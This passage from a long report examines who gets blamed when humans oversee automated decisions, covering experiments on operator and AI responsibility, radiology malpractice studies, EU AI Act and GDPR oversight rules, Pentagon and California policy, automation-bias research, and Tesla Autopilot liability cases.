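In one experiment, 260 people read that the nurse had to approve each decision (in the loop), could only step in (on the loop), or was out of the loop. Each party's rating was almost the same in the first two cases. Taking the nurse out of the loop greatly changed the nurse's rating (d above 1.39), presumably by lowering it, and also changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73). Astra's rating stayed about the same throughout. The participants' intuitions match Douer and Meyer's model,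 in which an operator has the same share in the outcome whether in the loop or on it.

The other experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether Astra met two conditions that some philosophers set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and at least one person must understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when Astra didn't meet these conditions, although this explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and about 3% for the board. They held the nurse just as responsible for running a badly designed system as a well-designed one, which is close to what Elish means by a moral crumple zone.

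### How responsible operators feel

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone and gave them seven seconds to respond to each of ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some participants a simulated AI blocked two, four or five of these actions as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

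Participants who had only one action left felt much less responsible than the rest, but those with two actions felt as responsible as those with six. The reported test result implies that the number of available actions explains about 36% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and the option did not make the one-action group feel as responsible as the others.

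The one-action group also made the best decisions, since the AI never blocked the right action when there was one. Operators therefore felt least responsible in the safest arrangement. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might respond with "pseudo-choices", useless extra options that make it look as if the operator is deciding. An operator could then feel responsible without gaining any effective control.

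### Radiologists who disagree with AI

For a radiologist deciding whether to override software, it matters how a jury would treat a mistake. In 2025 a team at Brown University published an experiment in which 1,334 people acted as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage who sided with the patient:

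| What the jurors read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged what the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points in the brain case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI missed it too, this did not significantly help the defence unless jurors also learned how rarely the AI missed anything.

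Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people think of AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right. A simpler explanation for the higher blame after a correct alert is that the alert gave the radiologist a good reason to look again. Dismissing an alert is less careless if half of all alerts are false, and if the AI rarely misses a bleed, any bleed it missed was probably hard to see. If the jurors reasoned this way, they used the error rates sensibly and were not necessarily biased.

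Radiologists have the same incentive under either explanation. In the brain case, the alert made jurors about 30% more likely to side against a radiologist who wrongly dismissed it (72.9 ÷ 56.3). This raises A in the override formula, the loss from overriding a machine that was right. An unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so a radiologist who mainly fears being sued should rarely dismiss an alert. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests, as Grayson Baird, who worked on the study, points out in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

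Radiologists may be able to reduce the penalty by forming their own opinion first. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, by the same group, gave 282 people the brain case with a correct AI alert. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alert, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share was 52.9% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, although the wrong conclusion and the injury were the same. Reading every scan twice takes time, which would reduce one of the software's benefits.

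Juries may also judge a doctor by whether the AI agreed with a treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The new study added German participants, including 248 doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. In the experiment, a cancer patient was harmed after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

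The 1,202 Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose at 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's agreement raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German doctors also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). The 1,358 other Germans gave ratings of 4.73 and 5.24, a smaller difference. In these cases, doctors who followed the AI were judged somewhat less harshly even though the treatment went wrong.

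### When people blame the machine more

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) found that people blamed an AI more than its human reviewer when the reviewer had little to do. Its 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information. When the AI only searched and organised documents, they rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 and the AI's at 1.99. When the AI did most of the analysis and the human mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, the ratings were 3.87 for the human and 4.76 for the AI.

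The stories changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Participants rated only the reviewer and the AI, so some of the blame they gave the AI might have gone to its developer or the court if the questionnaire had included them.

Three studies in Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* (2025) found no general tendency to favour humans or machines. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. People can also hold machines to stricter expectations. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report that in a moral dilemma people blame robots more for failing to act than for acting, but blame humans more for acting.

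These results conflict less than they seem to. In both Awad's and Meier's experiments, people mostly blamed whoever had clearly made a mistake. The studies disagree more when the human and the machine both contributed, perhaps partly because their designs differed. Avery's drivers were at the wheel when the car crashed, while Liu and Li's reviewer had handed over most of the work. Avery also used a single scale, so assigning more fault to the AI reduced the driver's share. Liu and Li used separate scales, so participants could blame both heavily or neither.

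### Is the blame misplaced?

An experiment can show whom people blame, but not who deserves blame. Kneer, who has studied public attitudes to autonomous weapons, treats these as separate questions. To test the philosophical arguments, suppose a nurse must approve rankings from triage software, one every ten seconds, and sees only the rankings. The software gives low priority to a man having a heart attack. The nurse approves the ranking, and the man dies in the waiting room.

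One argument for blaming the nurse is that she accepted the role. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argue in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a high-ranking officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, and could then fairly be blamed for it. This is more convincing for an officer who can refuse to use the weapon than for a nurse who would lose her job for refusing. She did accept some duties with the job, such as staying alert and reporting faults, and she would deserve blame if she had been watching a film. She might also deserve it if she knew that ten seconds was too short and told nobody, but blaming her for keeping quiet would not show that she could have spotted the heart attack.

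The opposing argument is that nobody deserves blame for failing to do the impossible. Faas and colleagues apply the usual conditions for blame, causation and knowledge, to operators. The nurse's approval helped cause the death, but she is not to blame because she had no way to know the ranking was wrong. This defence fails if she could have known, for example because the man was sitting in front of her clutching his chest.

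Someone else may still be to blame if the nurse is excused. *In the loop, out of sync* cites an argument by Köhler and colleagues that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover most supposed responsibility gaps. Under those standards, the hospital managers who decided that ten seconds was enough would be to blame. The case is therefore not a responsibility gap, but the nurse becomes a moral crumple zone if people blame her.

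There is a gap only if the case changes. Suppose the hospital tested the software thoroughly and gave the nurse ten minutes to examine the man, but his symptoms were so unusual that neither she nor any other careful nurse would have recognised them. If the software's designers also could not have foreseen its error, nobody seems to have done anything wrong.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that even cases like this leave no gap, because blame is only one way to hold someone responsible. The family can demand an explanation from the hospital, and the hospital can correct the software or stop using it. These responses are valuable, but the family could receive all of them and still find nobody who deserves blame. That is what Matthias meant by a gap, so his disagreement with Tigard is partly about what to call responsibility.

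In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about such gaps to specify when they arise and what harm they do, and rejects Sparrow's concern that they would make a war unjust. In the changed case, the hospital could compensate the family without anyone being at fault, and investigators could still find out what went wrong, as the NTSB does after a crash. Patients already die of conditions that careful doctors fail to recognise. This is a good answer for an isolated death, but it is weaker if organisations can choose unpredictable software because it makes them harder to blame, since they would then have less reason to prevent the next death.

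In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher warned that people who want to punish someone for a harm may blame a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. The triage experiments show how this could happen, since participants held the nurse equally responsible however good the system was. Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that gaps in responsibility can be welcome when every available choice wrongs someone. If two patients are equally ill and there is only one bed, letting software choose could spare the nurse from feeling guilty about the patient who dies.

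That argument does not apply to the man with the heart attack, because there was a right answer and the software got it wrong. A hospital that has closed half its beds to save money could also abuse the argument by describing the resulting deaths as tragic choices, even though its managers could have avoided having to choose.

Some of the blame in the experiments is therefore fair. Awad's standby driver was supposed to steer away from the pedestrian but did not, and nothing in the story suggests that doing so was impossible. It is harder to defend the participants' tendency to blame the car less. The judge in Avery's bail story had to review the case independently, so he deserves as much blame for following a bad recommendation from a human as for following one from a machine.

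### From questionnaires to courts and workplaces

Participants in these studies read a short, undisputed account that they knew was fictional, whereas jurors in a real trial hear lawyers and experts contest the facts, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with one another. Avery notes that group discussion can push people towards more extreme positions, which might make fumble bias worse, but none of the experiments tested this. Participants in the radiology studies decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and did not set damages or divide the blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the software's maker.

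Many cases never reach a trial. According to Penn State, most malpractice claims settle out of court, where the result depends on what each side's lawyers expect a jury to do. A grand jury indicted Rafaela Vasquez, but a prosecutor had already decided not to charge Uber. The experiments also don't rule out large verdicts against manufacturers, since a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable in 2025 for a fatal crash involving a distracted driver.

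Public opinion may also have changed since some of these studies. Awad and colleagues collected their data between 2016 and 2019, when few people had used an automated car or a capable AI system. Attitudes to medical AI seem to have been more stable. Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans in 2023 as the earlier experiment had, though even that survey is now three years old.

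The experiments are even weaker evidence about employers. The participants were outsiders with nothing at stake, whereas a manager may have chosen the software, want to protect that decision and need to keep experienced staff. A manager can also discipline someone without convincing a jury. The vignettes all begin with a harm, while most of the overrides a manager sees injure no one and may only cause delay or expense. Personnel records, such as those the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over, would be much better evidence of how employers treat staff who depart from a machine's advice.

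## Laws that require human oversight, and whether it works

Legislators have responded to automated decisions mainly by requiring a person to oversee them. European law, Pentagon policy and a California law all do this, but they differ in what they require beyond the person's presence. The most detailed rules, in the EU's AI Act, do not apply yet.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores borrowers, triages emergency patients or estimates for the police who may become a victim of crime. It exempts military systems and leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what developers must enable a system's overseers to do:

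- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, border guards and asylum officials, although a false match can lead them to detain the wrong person.

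*Article 26*, published on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or forbids an employer to penalise overrides. An insurer could give its doctors formal authority to override the software and still set targets that discourage them from doing so. A regulator might argue that this isn't real authority, but the text doesn't settle the point.

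Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

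Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If Spain's VioGén counts as AI under the Act and its design stays the same, the police could have until then to comply. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

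### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It allows such decisions only in limited cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent, and the person can then usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

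The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the law by adding an employee who approves everything. European regulators' guidance closes part of this loophole by requiring the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, closed another part. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

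The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. As Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports, the court feared that organisations could otherwise circumvent Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. It also read the article as a prohibition in principle, so individuals do not have to invoke it first, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

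Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to Douer and Meyer's measure, because it depends on how much the score influences the result rather than on who signs the decision. But the court didn't say how heavily a decision must rely on a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that departs from the score in 5% of cases might or might not meet the test. The GDPR would not settle the question for VioGén, because a separate directive governs police data.

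In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate reform from the one that delayed the AI Act. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft circulated among the member states dropped that change.

### Pentagon policy and California's insurance law

The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every situation. The duty on individuals is firmer. According to the department, anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow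 the law of war.

The directive covers only weapons, so it probably does not govern software such as Maven when it only helps people choose targets, even though reviewers face the longest lists in that work.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

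A Senate committee wants to put the human-judgement requirement into law. Its draft defence bill would also require systems to let operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not describe what human judgement would look like. A law that makes operators responsible without specifying what they must be able to control could easily create moral crumple zones, in which operators are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

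California is more specific about the reviewer's work. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A tool like nH Predict would have trouble meeting this rule, but nH Predict serves Medicare Advantage plans, where federal law overrides most state rules.

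ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. Licensed doctors signed the refusals, so a law that required only a doctor's decision would not have prevented them. California's law also requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, which would make such refusals unlawful in the plans it covers, but an inspector would need timing records to prove that a doctor had not read the file.

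### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect. In experiments, people judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly, follow bad advice and often override good advice.

An oversight rule can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. If critics object that a risk score is inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that an official makes the final decision, so it never has to show that the score is good enough to use. If using the score later harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame that official. Green concludes that oversight rules give a false sense of security and help the people who chose the system avoid accountability.

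He would replace them with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising for European policy too.

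In the triage experiments, a poor design did not reduce the blame placed on the nurse, which supports Green's point about blame. His claim that the rules encourage agencies to adopt bad software has weaker support. It is a plausible reading of how officials defend their systems, but he did not measure whether agencies with an oversight rule adopt more such systems.

### The case for keeping the rules

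People do sometimes catch serious errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could see other records and had the caller's account. Robodebt shows the risk of removing staff who can catch such errors.

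Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that citizens in a democracy can hold their government to account only if identifiable people answer for its decisions, and that those people must be able to feel the effect of a penalty, which software cannot. They attribute "ethics sinks", where responsibility disappears, to design choices and deny that AI makes them inevitable. But they say staff must be able to verify that the system is working correctly, a condition many workplaces do not meet.

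In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a small effect). Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person and improve it when the person was better. These results support Green's demand that an agency should prove its overseers help. They do not justify removing people everywhere, because an average can hide rare but disastrous errors that only a person would catch.

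Green and the defenders of oversight disagree most about systems for which no such proof exists. Green would keep an agency from using them. A plain oversight rule lets the agency use them and requires an employee to catch the errors, which is very hard to defend if the employee has 20 seconds per case.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

The AI Act explicitly names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. It requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning in the manual without knowing that a hospital will give each nurse 300 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning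 exists, but would struggle to prove that a nurse accepted a ranking out of bias rather than because she agreed with it.

Awareness alone seems to do little to protect people from bad automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some doctors saw correct advice from a chatbot, and the others saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average scores for diagnosis were 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the damage, but it did not prevent it.

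### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter standard than having a person present. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing, which one of the triage experiments varied. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant people's reasons, so its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it and accepts that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

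Suppose software recommends that an insurer stop paying for a patient's nursing care on Friday, and a doctor at the insurer has to approve this. On Wednesday the patient falls and can no longer stand alone, which is a good reason to continue the care. Software that uses only data from the day of admission will still recommend Friday. The software and doctor together still respond to the fall if the doctor reads the new notes and extends the care, but not if the doctor approves the recommendation in 1.2 seconds.

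Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. If the insurer wants short stays and its staff follow the software to meet a target, the arrangement responds closely to the wrong human reason. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) note in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the theory leaves this choice open. They draw on a distinction between proximal reasons, close to a single action, and distal ones, such as plans and values. The software could satisfy a proximal reason by predicting the discharge date accurately, but still fail the distal aim of getting the patient home safely.

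Tracing requires someone who both understands the software's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for the decision. The doctor knows that patients will hold her responsible, but she may not know how often the software is wrong. The engineer who built it knows its weaknesses but thinks of the decision as the doctor's, so neither of them meets the condition. The insurer could tell the doctor the error rates and what data the software lacks. It could also make an executive who understands the tool answerable for using it.

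The executive's example shows that an arrangement can be under meaningful human control even when the doctor has no effective control over the cases she signs. A court that finds the arrangement under human control should therefore not infer that the doctor is the person to blame.

It is impractical for a person to approve every step an AI agent takes. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. They propose that she set rules and values in advance, say when the agent must stop and ask, and then inspect its records and revise the rules. She would be answerable for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable here means having a duty to give reasons, which is milder than being blamed. But an employer could easily treat the two as the same, and an employee whose manager wrote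 the rules never had the chance to take precautions.

### Evidence on ways to help reviewers

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways regulators can check compliance: a checklist, which is cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, and an experiment with real overseers, which costs much more. Experimenters have tested several oversight measures, most of which the AI Act leaves to developers and employers.

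| Measure | Weakness it addresses | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | Reviewers cannot examine the case | No minimum; "necessary support" might include time |
| Independent information | Reviewers see only what the machine selected | A separate second check, for biometric matches only |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Accepting is safer for the employee | Authority to override, but no protection from penalties |
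| Practice | Skills fade and failures are unfamiliar | Training, but no regular practice |
| Forced pauses | Reviewers accept the output at once | Nothing specific |
| Explanations | Reviewers cannot see the machine's reasons | Ability to interpret the output |

The other measures require enough time, but having enough time does not cure automation bias. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to change a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them worse.

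The hotline staff did well with information from outside the algorithm. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice is an easier way to protect their judgement, but it can also make them less likely to accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They also sought a colleague's opinion less often when they disagreed with the AI.

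Adding a second reviewer may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task made automation errors as often as people working alone. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events the machine had not flagged. The AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately, which may work better than having them work together, provided the second does not know what the first decided.

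A right to refuse an AI's output is worth little if using it means extra work, because people then need a stronger reason to override the AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. An employer could therefore catch more errors by letting reviewers reject an output without having to correct it.

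Removing every deterrent to overriding an algorithm has risks too. American bail judges are free to depart from risk scores, and Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Punishing every override would also deter the 10% of judges who improve on the algorithm. Employers should therefore protect staff who override in good faith, but also tell them how their overrides turned out.

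Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact despite little recent practice, but they had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. An hour of hand-flying would not necessarily restore these two skills, so practice should include diagnosing faults.

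Practicing with a machine that sometimes fails also seems to make people check it more. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Elin Bahner and colleagues, 2008), a 24-person experiment, participants who had encountered rare failures during training verified more of the machine's later advice. Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms that came with a supposed AI's rating. The most experienced rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for the least experienced.

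In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for instance by delaying the advice or making them decide first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives software companies a reason to leave them out.

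Pauses can also injure people. In a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians, Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Clinicians abandoned the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early after the alert delayed treatment for four patients. The alert interrupted clinicians' own orders, but a pause before accepting a machine's advice could delay urgent treatment in the same way.

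Reviewers can also learn to click through a pause meant for review. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes how oversight rules become prompts on an operator's screen, leaving the operator formally responsible but with no practical way to interrupt or dissent.

Lawmakers and engineers often favour having AI systems explain their outputs, but explanations have done poorly in experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement was not statistically significant. Some of the highlighted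 areas had nothing to do with the illness, which should have warned the clinicians that the model was unreliable.

Explanations can even make errors more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a chatbot's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the chatbot's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check.

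*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI advice when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze alone. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced this reliance. An explanation that takes as long to check as the original decision is unlikely to help a reviewer with a daily quota.

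## Moving liability from operators to makers

Longer reviews, regular practice and easier ways to reject a machine's output all cost money. Employers and manufacturers have more reason to pay for them if they must pay for the harm that an operator fails to prevent. Liability law determines whether they must, and most claims and prosecutions still begin with the operator.

### Negligence, product liability and crime

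People are negligent if they owed someone a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused harm as a result. Negligence is usually easy to prove against a driver who ran a red light. To prove that a car's engineers were negligent, the victim has to reconstruct years of design decisions from documents the manufacturer holds.

Product liability is meant to hold the manufacturer responsible, and it is usually strict, so a maker can be liable for a defective product no matter how careful it was. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the two tests Florida's courts use for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any use the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the other, it is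 defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The victim needs expert witnesses to prove the defect, and the maker can reply that the user caused the accident. A claim against the driver is cheaper, and the driver is usually insured.

Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for serious offences generally includes proving a state of mind such as recklessness. A phone record may be enough to show that a driver was reckless. But in a company, the knowledge that would make someone guilty is often spread among many employees, none of whom was at the scene.

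Traffic law has also long treated the person at the wheel as the driver. Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* describes how Milton Packin appealed a New Jersey speeding ticket in 1969, arguing that cruise control had set his speed. The judge ruled that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it. This was fair to Packin, who had chosen the speed himself. But the essay warns that the same rule gives designers an incentive to leave drivers just enough control that courts will blame the drivers for every crash.

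### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in a partially automated car.

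A Tesla engineer testified that no one had braked, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. The Associated Press reported from the same hearing that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. If so, the driver, Riad, was passing the car's attention test as it approached the red light.

Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. He also had to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune (2023)). Alcazar Lopez's wife, who blamed both Riad and Tesla, told reporters that the sentence was too lenient (Carrier Management (2023)). Prosecutors replied that the plea deal took account of all the evidence.

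Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The company confidentially settled a civil lawsuit over the crash in September 2025, according to Reuters' *Tesla settles two 2019 California autopilot crash lawsuits* (2025). So no jury considered whether Autopilot's design had contributed to the deaths. Experts quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the charges as a warning to other drivers, but the case gave manufacturers no comparable warning.

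### The evidence in Benavides v. Tesla

Eight months before the Gardena crash, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and reached down for it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

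McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, a car takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance, several times longer than most drivers in the takeover experiments needed. He knew that the car would not stop for signs and that driving safely was his job. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 mph on that road, and he had pressed the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

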